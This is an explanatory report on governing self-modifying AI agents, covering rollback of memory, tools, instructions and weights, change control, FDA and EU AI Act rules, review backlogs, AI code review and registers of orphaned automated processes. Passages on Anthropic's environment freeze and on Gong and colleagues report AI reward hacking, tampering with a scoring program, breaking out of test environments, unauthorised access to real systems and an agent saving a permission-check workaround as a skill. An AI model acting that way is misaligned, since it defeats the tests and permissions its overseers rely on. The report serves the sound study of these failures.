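On 12 May the bank's manager might open the agent's instruction file, find the line about offering refunds early and restore February's version. Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that a repair like this often comes too late. While the altered instructions are in force, they affect what the agent does and what it saves. Its saved memories then keep the altered behaviour going after someone restores the file, and if the organisation trains a model on the agent's work, the model's weights can preserve that behaviour too. Tallam calls this a ratchet, because the longer managers wait, the less they achieve by restoring the instruction file, which is the part they can see.

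Tallam tested the argument on an agent that used GPT-4.1-mini. Its original instructions called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited version called for quick, decisive ones. In a training phase under the edited instructions, simulated users rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent chose what to remember. Tallam then restored the original instructions but kept the memories. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the agent's answers to five difficult workplace questions showed the quick, decisive style.

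| Instructions | Memories | Score for decisive style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | From training | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | From training | 5.4 |

The edit had raised the score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the restoration.

The experiment did not include an agent that met the same users but kept its original instructions throughout. Such an agent might have saved the same memories about the users' love of speed, so some or all of the 3.4 points could come from the users and not from the edited instructions. Restoring the original instructions would not have restored the behaviour in either case, but the explanation affects where a manager would look for the cause.

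In April 2026 Tallam ran a second experiment with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the original agent's. On average, about 0.78 of the change remained for one model and 0.80 for the other. This is weaker support than it appears, because the memories were 50 general technical questions and answers that were the same in every run, so they had not formed under the edited instructions. They were also brief, and GPT-4o-mini's answers stayed short after the restoration, at 575 characters compared with 1,580 originally. Tallam acknowledged that almost any addition to what a model reads might shift its answers this much, and planned a larger study that would also clear the memories.

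One condition in that larger study has a predictable result. If the weights are fixed, and someone restores the instructions and clears the memories, the model receives exactly the same input as the original agent and will behave in the same way, apart from random variation. The ratchet is therefore a sound warning about restoring one part and leaving the others, but it is not a law that self-modification is irreversible.

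### What a rollback has to restore

By 12 May, the bank's refund lesson exists in five places.

| Where the lesson is now | What the bank has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Memory, in the first note and 61 later ones | Remove all 62, or restore the memory of 2 March |
| Tools, as the one-step refund program | Delete it, and check whether other tools call it |
| Instructions, as the line about early refunds | Restore the earlier file |
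| Weights, through the retraining on 1 May | Restore April's model and remove the bad conversations from the training data |
| Outside the agent, in payments, promises to customers and notes that other agents copied | Correct each one separately |

The bank should first stop the agent from saving anything new, or the agent may write the lesson back while staff are removing it. The bank should then restore the agent's parts to versions that worked together, because February's instructions may refer to a tool that the agent replaced in March. The rollback should also cover any changes the agent made to its own workflow, permissions or scheduled tasks. OpenClaw agents stored what they learned in six different forms, so staff who know only about the memory file could easily miss some of it.

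Restoring all the agent's notes to their 2 March state is the simplest method, but it also discards sound notes saved since then. Suppose the agent has saved 900 notes since that date, and 838 of them are sound. One may record that the fee for a replacement card rose to £8 in April, and without it the agent will quote the wrong fee. The bank can remove just the 62 bad notes if it keeps data lineage for the agent's notes too, so that each note lists the earlier notes the agent was using when it wrote it.

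The restored agent also has to stay repaired. If customers still give five stars for refunds and the agent still learns from the stars, the same problem may return in another ten weeks. Chen and colleagues stress that blocking a harmful action is different from repairing its cause, and that researchers must retest a repair after the agent resumes learning. They found little evidence from such tests, and little on repairing the later effects of an earlier change.

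### Change control for an agent

The easiest safeguard to add is a warning in the agent's instructions, but its effect varies. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised its refusals of requests for malicious code from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Liu and colleagues found that a warning cut Gemini-3-Pro's use of malicious downloads from 95 to under 3 per cent but made almost no difference to Seed-OSS-36B. In customer service, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers in every case, with or without the warning.

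Organisations already have a stronger method for ordinary software called change control, in which they record, test and approve a change before it takes effect. To apply this to a self-modifying agent, the bank has to separate proposing a change from activating it. The agent may write a note or a tool at any time, but the new item waits in a holding area where it can't influence real cases.

The record has to cover every part that can change. The bank might label one approved combination "release 41" and list the exact versions of the model, memory, instructions, tools and workflow in it. In a deployment checklist, Shao and colleagues recommend marking known safe versions, testing the rollback mechanism and keeping a log that nobody can alter. The agent must also be unable to alter the log, since an agent that can edit its own files might otherwise edit the log too.

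Before activating a change, the bank runs the changed agent on a fixed set of cases, including some where the right response is to refuse or to ask a person. As with a retrained model, it should compare the results with those of the last version a person approved, because a series of small declines in performance could otherwise go unnoticed. The set also needs to be large enough to catch uncommon errors. If a new note makes the agent mishandle 2 per cent of cases, a test of 100 random cases has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them.

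Approval can then depend on risk. A note that a customer prefers letters to emails might take effect automatically after the tests, while a tool that pays out money should wait for a person. Tallam offers a score for how much attention each part needs:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) ÷ (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the part changes, c how strongly it affects the rest of the agent's behaviour, r how easily staff can reverse a change and o how easily they can observe it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With Tallam's illustrative values, which are guesses, the instruction file scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and self-modified weights 0.90. The score leaves out what the agent is able to do. The line about early refunds was easy to read and reverse, but it was in an agent that could spend the bank's money.

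Some changes should always need a person's approval, especially changes to the tests, the approval rules and the agent's permissions. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, explain that an evaluator that rewards finished tasks without checking for broken permissions will keep selecting unsafe updates. Chen and colleagues also distinguish permission to store something from permission to act on it. The bank's agent may save a note that a manager once approved a large refund, but the payment system shouldn't accept that note as approval for the next refund.

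Finally, the bank needs to trace what each change produced. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and saves it as a reusable skill. The skill scores well, so later workflows use it, and a model trained on those workflows may learn the same workaround. Deleting the skill then doesn't change the workflows or the model. If every item has a list of its sources, staff can find everything that came from the skill, although they can't tell from the lists how strongly a few bad examples influenced a model's weights.

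### Medical devices with planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices that use AI in advance. Makers often want to improve these devices after release, and submitting a new application for every improvement would be slow. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can submit a plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without new applications.

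The maker of a program that looks for fractures in X-ray images might plan to retrain it every quarter on images from new scanners, and to release a new version only if it finds at least 95 per cent of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. In the assessment of effects, the maker might warn that the new version could raise more false alarms in children, and explain how it will check for them. The maker can release a version that passes to hospitals, but would have to ask the FDA whether a version that also looks for tumours needs a new application, because the plan did not include that change.

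The FDA first issued the guidance on 4 December 2024 and published the current version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. It applies to the FDA's three main routes for reviewing devices. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that it also covers labelling and quality systems, and explains when a change still requires a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance does not itself create legally enforceable duties.

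A plan like this suits changes that the maker can describe beforehand. The bank could not have listed the refund lesson in February, because nobody had thought of it. It could still have listed kinds of change, allowing the agent to save notes about the wording of its answers but not to write tools that move money. That rule would have barred the one-step tool, though the refund note might still have been allowed as a note about wording.

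### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must assess whether such a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Someone other than the original provider who makes such a change may legally become the provider and take on its duties.

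These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to apply to systems classed as high-risk because of their use from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

It can be hard to tell which changes are substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that uses a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, adds attendance records and has it analyse videos, the change is probably substantial. It is less clear whether the change is substantial if the retailer only retrains the tool on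 the latest year's applications, or lowers the score needed for the shortlist. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

Foreseen changes are exempt, so the first assessment matters, and Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw it. A provider might write that its agent "will learn from experience" and treat every later change as foreseen. Regulators could discourage this by accepting changes as foreseen only if they come with limits and tests, as the FDA's plans do.

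Even a well-planned change to one system can cause trouble in another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where system A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and system C uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes A more accurate for elderly patients, as its plan allowed. But C's makers tested C with A's old estimates, so C may now raise alarms too late for some patients, although nobody has changed it. The hospital would have to test the two systems together to find out.

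The Act also fits awkwardly with agents that find new uses for themselves. A company that turns a general-purpose AI system into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the system's purpose. But a general assistant that a company gives to all its staff might save the lesson that managers like to see job applicants in order of merit, and then start ranking every batch of CVs that someone asks it to summarise. Schnurr writes that the rule is not well suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour, and that regulators may need to clarify who is responsible.

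## Changes that arrive faster than people can review them

Change control works only if someone has time to look at each change. Suppose programmers and agents at the imaginary bank submit 120 software changes a day, and its ten reviewers can check ten each, or 100 in all. The backlog grows by 20 a day, so after 30 working days 600 changes are waiting, which is six days' work for all ten reviewers.

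The bank is still following its rules, because no change takes effect without a full review. But an urgent repair now waits six days unless someone moves it up the queue. Between the author's test and the review, 600 other changes go through, so the software is somewhat different from the version the author tested.

Two more reviewers would stop the queue from growing, though the 600 changes would still be waiting. If AI tools then doubled the number of changes, the bank would need 24 reviewers. Without hiring, it can cut production from 120 changes a day to 100, but some of the changes it loses would be repairs. It can also review less carefully, cutting the time for each change from 48 minutes to 40, or to 20 if there were 240 changes a day. The records would still show that a person had reviewed everything. Or it can automate some of the reviewing, which costs little, but the bank then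 runs changes that none of its staff has read, including any faults the software missed.

### The freeze at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a backlog of training environments and slowed production in April 2026. A training environment consists of a task, a workspace where a model attempts it, and a program that scores the attempt. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

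A training environment might ask a model to repair a program and give full marks if the program passes all its tests. If the model can edit the tests, it can get full marks by deleting the ones that fail, and training then makes it more likely to do so again. Researchers call this reward hacking. A task that is impossible to complete honestly is just as harmful, because only cheating earns a reward.

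Models carry habits from training into other tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, staff noticed a model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had learned this from training environments that did mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Software checked every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged, and staff couldn't filter or fix faults as fast as they appeared. Staff also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. They traced this to several misconfigurations, and found other problems in code that had grown messy.

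Anthropic then froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated those only after repair. The flagged environments were already in use, so the earlier checks had either missed the faults or not led to repairs.

A freeze helps little if people keep producing changes. The bank's reviewers could clear their 600 changes in six days, but if programmers kept writing 120 a day, 720 new ones would be waiting by then. Anthropic had environment owners spend the month testing and repairing their environments. It also set a specification that every environment must meet, rebuilt its review process and required each repaired environment to pass again before it returned to training.

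Some faulty environments stayed in training even after the software had flagged them, because reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms. This could happen if most flags are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and the software flags 90 of them along with 180 sound ones. Two in three flags are then false, so a busy reviewer who dismisses them all will usually be right. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which should help, although reviewers may then need more time for each one.

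Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real faulty environments to see what effect they could have. In simulations, the model was prone to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and was willing to tamper with the program that scored it. It misbehaved less before this training. Because all 80 environments were faulty, the experiment is better evidence of what such environments can teach a model than of how much harm they do when mixed with sound ones. Anthropic suspects that faults it missed may have contributed to incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

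### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that kept production going and changed how it reviewed code instead. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of changes each engineer merged into the shared code. The researchers analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

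The average active developer made 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The company's total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
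| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate what happened because the total grew so much. For every 100 changes before, there were 310 after. People commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100, so they were doing more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Approving a change without comment isn't necessarily careless, since a good change may not need one. But the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, and one would expect larger changes to attract more comments.

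A manager who followed only the overall merge times would also have thought that the delay was over. The slowest tenth of all changes took at least 66 hours from first draft to merging at the peak in 2025, and this figure then fell. Among changes that got a human review with comments, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting changes bypass its careful reviewers, who had not become any faster.

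### What a revert rate leaves out

Although review became less careful, reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all changes. He et al. also looked at what developers did in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. The developers were busier than usual, but no more inclined towards bug fixes than towards new features. These findings are decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse.

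A revert rate mostly reflects faults that somebody notices soon and finds easier to undo than to repair. It misses a security hole that nobody has found, or a wrong calculation that a programmer corrects with a further change. The number of failures can also grow while the rate stays the same. If the bank undoes 2 per cent of its changes, that is 20 failures among 1,000 changes but 62 among 3,100. At the company in the study, reverts per developer rose an estimated 1.4-fold, while all changes per developer rose 1.8-fold.

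The rate is an even weaker measure of understanding. An engineer can undo a change without knowing why it failed, and a change that works may stay in place for years even though nobody can explain it. The rate could even fall because people understand the software less, since they have to know what it should do before they can notice that it does something else.

### Intellectual debt

The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain coined the term "intellectual debt" for using what works without knowing why. In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), he argued that people take on this debt when they accept a machine-learning system's answers without looking for the theory behind them. Medicine has long done something similar. For example, doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieves pain.

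Suppose an agent rewrites the bank's fraud scoring to run twice as fast, the tests pass and a reviewer approves the change. Nobody notices that the new code is faster because it ignores payments more than 90 days old. A year later criminals start using accounts that have been idle for six months, and the fraud continues while the engineers spend a week finding out why the model misses them. In that week they do the work of understanding the change that the bank put off when it approved it. If the criminals had never tried this, the bank would have had the extra speed without ever doing that work, so putting it off can be reasonable when little depends on the software.

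*Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, a set of lecture notes, distinguishes intellectual debt, the inability to explain a system, from technical debt, the inability to maintain one. The lecturer partly disagrees with Zittrain about the cause of intellectual debt. In the lecturer's view, an organisation can largely manage a single opaque model by monitoring and retraining it, but worse debt builds up when separate teams each build one part of a system and nobody is responsible for understanding the whole, as happened with the NSA's alert list.

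Several recent experiments have measured how well programmers understand code that AI wrote for them. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short piece of code themselves, produce another with an AI chat tool, and only read a description of a third task. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in finished code for the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

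| Code | Errors found | Average time spent looking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

With AI, participants finished the programming in about 14 and a half minutes instead of nearly 25. They later lost 30 seconds of the ten minutes they had saved, and missed a few more errors, so the debt looks minor on tasks this small. But each task involved a single function, and participants looked for the errors in the same session, when they could still remember much of what they had written. The experiment can't show what happens when someone returns to a large system a year later, when their own code may also have become unfamiliar.

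A reviewer is usually reading code they have never seen, and in the past they could ask an author who knew it well. If AI produced the change, the author understands it less well. Authors may not realise this, since 18 of the 33 participants who rated their understanding gave both pieces of code the same score.

Other results are mixed. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, helped people work on an existing program without improving their understanding of it, though only 15 people took part. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI. They also cite one in which students who built a website with a coding agent could answer far fewer questions about their own code than students who used a chatbot. This last result is worrying because companies increasingly use agents,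 and someone who hands over a whole task has less reason to read the code.

### Software that reviews software

AI companies have gone furthest in automating review. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude also reviews the code there, although a person still approves each change. How much protection that approval adds depends on whether the person reads the code or only Claude's review.

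Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, included the bug among its five most important comments 71.9 per cent of the time, up from 47.7 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. A review cost about $3, so the bank could have its 120 daily changes reviewed for about $360 a day.

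The researchers chose these bugs so that human reviewers had originally caught half and missed half. The AI reviewer found 64 per cent of the bugs people had missed, so people and software together found 82 per cent of the full set. But the AI reviewer overlooked a fifth of the bugs people had caught.

The AI reviewers did worse on large changes, and much worse on 800 changes from one company's private code, partly because fewer of the bugs in that code were visible in the changed lines, so a reviewer had to know more about the rest of the system. The bank's software is probably more like this private code than like a popular open-source project.

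False alarms are a separate problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. At OpenAI, where software reviews every change, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, chose to miss some real errors in order to raise fewer false alarms. They judge a comment by its expected value:

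value = p × s − v − (1 − p) × f

Here p is the chance that the comment is right, s the time a correct comment saves, v the time it takes to check and f the extra time lost to a false alarm. Suppose s, v and f are 60, 10 and 20 minutes. A comment with a 50 per cent chance of being right saves 10 minutes on average, but one with a 30 per cent chance loses 6. Programmers who receive many comments that lose them time will probably start ignoring the tool, much as Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags.

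Anthropic reports far fewer false alarms from its own code reviewer. Its engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect, according to InfoQ (2026). That is encouraging, but the figure would leave out any mistaken findings that engineers accepted without checking.

### When author and reviewer share blind spots

Two reviewers that each catch 70 per cent of errors would together catch 91 per cent if their misses were unrelated, but only 70 per cent if they missed the same errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI-written checks tend to repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the code. It cites a 2025 study in which the errors of AI-written tests clustered tightly while people's errors were widely spread.

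OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught a larger share of known errors in code written by people than in code written by the model. This could be because the model misses the same kinds of errors when reviewing as when writing, or because errors in its code are harder to find.

Using a different model as the reviewer does not reliably help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and could correct it.

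| Author | Correct without review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

As the objection would predict, Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own work, but Codex gained a good deal. When Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than its independence.

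*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers some support for mixing models. Song planted 150 errors in code and documents that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of them, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent. However, two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, and the errors of more accurate models overlapped more. Adding a second model from a different company therefore gives only partial protection.

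People still have to find out what the automated reviewer misses. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The bank could let software clear the 40 least risky of its 120 daily changes. Its staff would review the other 80 and use their remaining time to check 20 of the cleared changes, chosen at random. After 30 days they would have read 600 of the 1,200 cleared changes. If 12 of these had serious faults, about 12 of the 600 unread changes probably would too.

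## Automated processes with no list and no owner

Reviewers can read only the changes that someone sends them. A large organisation also runs scripts, bots and agents that nobody has changed for years, and nobody is left who can answer questions about some of them.

### How a process becomes orphaned

In March 2023 an analyst at the imaginary bank writes a short script. Customers who ask for a higher transfer limit need a risk code, and some don't have one. Every night at two, the script enters a 1, which means "standard risk", wherever the code is missing. She runs it from a service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. A year later she leaves. The bank closes her own login the same day, but the service account stays open, its password never expires, and the scheduler keeps running the script. Its error messages go to a mailbox that no longer exists.

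In 2025 the risk team renumbers the codes, and 1 now means "low risk, no further checks". The team consults every department it knows uses the codes, but nobody mentions the script. The script stays the same, but from then on it records customers nobody has assessed as "low risk".

If the analyst had used her own login instead of a service account, the script would have stopped on the day she left, and somebody would have had to find out what it did. Engineers prefer service accounts because the work continues when staff leave, but this also means a forgotten process can run for years.

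This gets worse when many people leave at once. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Between January and May 2025, one IRS research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. Officials said people across the agency had left on short notice, so those who stayed could find it hard to tell which AI projects were active, paused or cancelled. They also struggled to answer questions about some contracts, because the procurement staff who knew the technical details had left.

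### Why agents are hard to list

An organisation can find its servers by scanning its network for addresses, and its applications by checking what it has installed or pays for. Both searches often miss agents. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, whose company Roval sells software for governing agents, says that a single rented product may contain three, five or ten AI features, each with its own access to data. Suppliers switch many of them on by default. Baum has an interest in making the problem sound large, but the IRS had a similar problem. Its officials told the auditors they had not known that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, used AI in its service.

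An agent may also work through an employee's login. The log then records that J. Meyer raised a customer's limit, whether she did it or her agent did. A rate of 200 changes an hour suggests an agent, since few people work that fast, but a slower agent's entries look just like its user's. The bank could avoid this by giving each agent its own identity, linked to its owner and to the person it is acting for.

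Few organisations seem ready to do so. APRA (2026), the Australian financial regulator, reviewed a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025 and found that their systems for managing identities and access had not yet adjusted to agents. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity as part of the missing infrastructure. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans to work with industry on a framework for agents' identity and the authority people delegate to them, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

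Some agents exist only briefly. An agent that investigates a suspicious payment might start 20 helpers, each running for four minutes. A weekly scan would miss nearly all of them, while giving each one an entry would soon fill the register with agents that no longer exist. It makes more sense to register the program that starts the helpers, and to have it log each one's identity, permissions, and start and end times.

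### What a register entry holds

A register is an organisation's list of its automated processes. The bank's entry for the script might have looked like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Fill in missing risk codes on requests for higher transfer limits |
| Owner | Head of transfer limits, by name, with a named deputy |
| Data | Reads limit requests; writes to the customer risk table |
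| Permissions | One service account, which can change any customer's risk code |
| Version | 1.3, approved on 4 March 2023 |
| Expiry date | 4 March 2024, unless the owner renews it |
| How to stop it | Disable the nightly job; staff then assign the missing codes by hand |

With this entry, the risk team could have searched the data field for everything that writes to its table and found the script before it renumbered the codes. The permissions field also shows that the script could change every code, although it only needed to fill gaps.

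The owner needs the authority to change or stop the process, so the analyst would have been a poor choice even if she had stayed. An expiry date forces somebody to decide from time to time whether the bank still needs the process.

What counts as one process is not always obvious. The IRS built a tool to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later began using it to choose returns for ordinary audits. The inventory had one entry for all three uses. GAO argued for separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. IRS officials disagreed because the goal was similar in each case. GAO has the better argument, since a mistake in the research sample mainly spoils a study, while a mistake in the other units leads to audits of the wrong people.

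### Checking the register against the records

Entries go out of date unless someone compares them with what is running. Three kinds of record help, though each has gaps. Access logs show which accounts logged in and when, and an account that logs in at exactly two every morning probably belongs to software. Bills from cloud and AI companies reveal agents that use paid services, but not a script on a computer the bank already owns. Network records show traffic to an AI company's servers, but they miss an agent inside a supplier's product because its traffic comes from the supplier's systems.

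Contracts can fill some of that last gap. IRS procurement officials warned GAO that a keyword search might miss AI because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology, but an official who had tried such searches thought they were feasible. When GAO asked in May 2025, the agency had not reviewed its existing contracts for AI, leaving thousands of documents unexamined.

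The comparison should run in both directions. Any process missing from the list needs an owner, and an entry with no matching activity may describe a process that has stopped working without anyone noticing. IBM recommends continuous discovery over a single audit because new agents keep appearing. The advice is sound, although IBM sells tools for managing agents and has a commercial interest in giving it.

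### Process mining

Logs can also reveal what a forgotten process does. Process mining reconstructs an organisation's actual workflows from its event logs. Each event needs at least a case number, a time and the name of a step. One customer's request for a higher limit might leave these events:

| Case | Time | Step | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 501 | Monday 14:10 | Request received | Website |
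| 501 | Monday 14:25 | Identity checked | J. Meyer |
| 501 | Tuesday 02:00 | Risk code filled in | Service account 88 |
| 501 | Tuesday 09:15 | Increase approved | P. Okafor |

The software sorts the events by case and time, counts how often each step directly follows another, and draws a map of the result. Under the bank's procedure, approval comes straight after the identity check, and this happens in 640 of 1,000 cases. In the other 360, somebody or something fills in a risk code first, a step the procedure doesn't mention. The bank then uses the account number to find the script.

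Process mining can't find steps that aren't recorded as events. If the script had only read the requests and emailed a summary, the map would have matched the procedure exactly. Process mining also needs a way to connect events from different systems, which is difficult if the website and the payments department number their cases differently.

### Estimating what a register misses

After this search, some processes will still be on no list. The bank can estimate how many from the overlap between two lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

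Suppose the register holds 120 processes, a scan of the logs finds 100, and 60 appear in both. The scan has therefore found half of the registered processes. If it is equally good at finding unregistered ones, its 100 processes are half of the total:

total ≈ 120 × 100 ÷ 60 = 200.

The two lists together contain 120 + 100 − 60 = 160 different processes, so about 40 are on neither.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a registered process is no more likely than an unregistered one to appear in the scan, but this is usually false. Managers notice large, busy processes, which also leave many traces in the logs, while a script that runs once a quarter can be missing from both lists. The lists therefore overlap more than they would if they were independent, which makes the estimate too low.

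The error can be serious. Imagine that the bank really has 100 busy processes and 300 quiet ones.

| | Busy | Quiet | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Found by the scan | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| In both | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| True number | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Within each group the lists are independent, and the figures in the last column are the ones the bank started with. But the true total is 400, so 240 processes are on neither list, six times as many as the bank estimated. The bank could get the right answer by making a separate estimate for each group, although a single extra match, five instead of four, would lower the estimate for quiet processes from 300 to 240.

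The estimate can also be too high. If the lists use different names for the same process and the bank misses 10 of the 60 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 240. Short-lived agents also inflate the estimate when they appear on one list but stop running before staff compile the other. If staff built the register from an earlier log scan, the method fails altogether, because both lists will miss the same processes. On balance, it is safer to treat 200 as a minimum than as a best guess.

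### How complete registers are

The best evidence comes from audits of public bodies, and most of it is discouraging. The IRS inventory grew from 10 AI uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Much of the growth was new work, but 43 of the uses had begun before August 2022 and were not added to the internal inventory until 2023 or later. A tool that looks for possible threats among users of IRS systems took from November 2022 to June 2025 to appear in the inventory. GAO also found tools that were missing altogether, including several that criminal investigators used to gather information online. IRS policy covered all AI, but officials responsible for missing entries said they had not realised it applied to tools from contractors.

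An earlier GAO audit of 20 federal agencies found that only five had given comprehensive information about every AI use they reported. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the number of AI uses reported by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. At that rate, even a perfect list could be badly out of date within a year.

The US Small Business Administration published none of the inventories the law required from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* (2026). It had an internal list in 2024, but told auditors that missing documentation and staff turnover had kept it from publishing the list (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

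The Dutch government has a public register of algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that 70 government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, and that only 5 per cent of them were in the register. That figure overstates the register's gaps, because 167 of the systems were experiments and 141 had already ended. But the Dutch data protection authority found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, according to PrivacyWeb's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*.

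The Dutch government's Algorithm Register has since grown from 1,034 entries in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, but that growth doesn't show how much is still missing. *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025), a study by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, found that the ten largest municipalities kept poor inventories of their own algorithms. Poor inventories matter more than slow publication, because a city can't publish algorithms it hasn't listed.

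The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 published records in May 2025. By April 2026 there were 125. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments, or any tool that nobody had identified. The standard itself covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public. Asked in Parliament in February 2026 whether there was a register of AI systems across government, the minister pointed to this narrower standard (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

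Public registers also leave things out on purpose, so they understate what managers know. In December 2024 the IRS had 107 AI uses on its internal list and published 49 of them.

There is less official evidence on financial firms. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). APRA found weak controls over how firms retire AI systems. It told them to keep an inventory and assign an owner for every stage of a system's life, but its letter does not include the number of firms that already did so.

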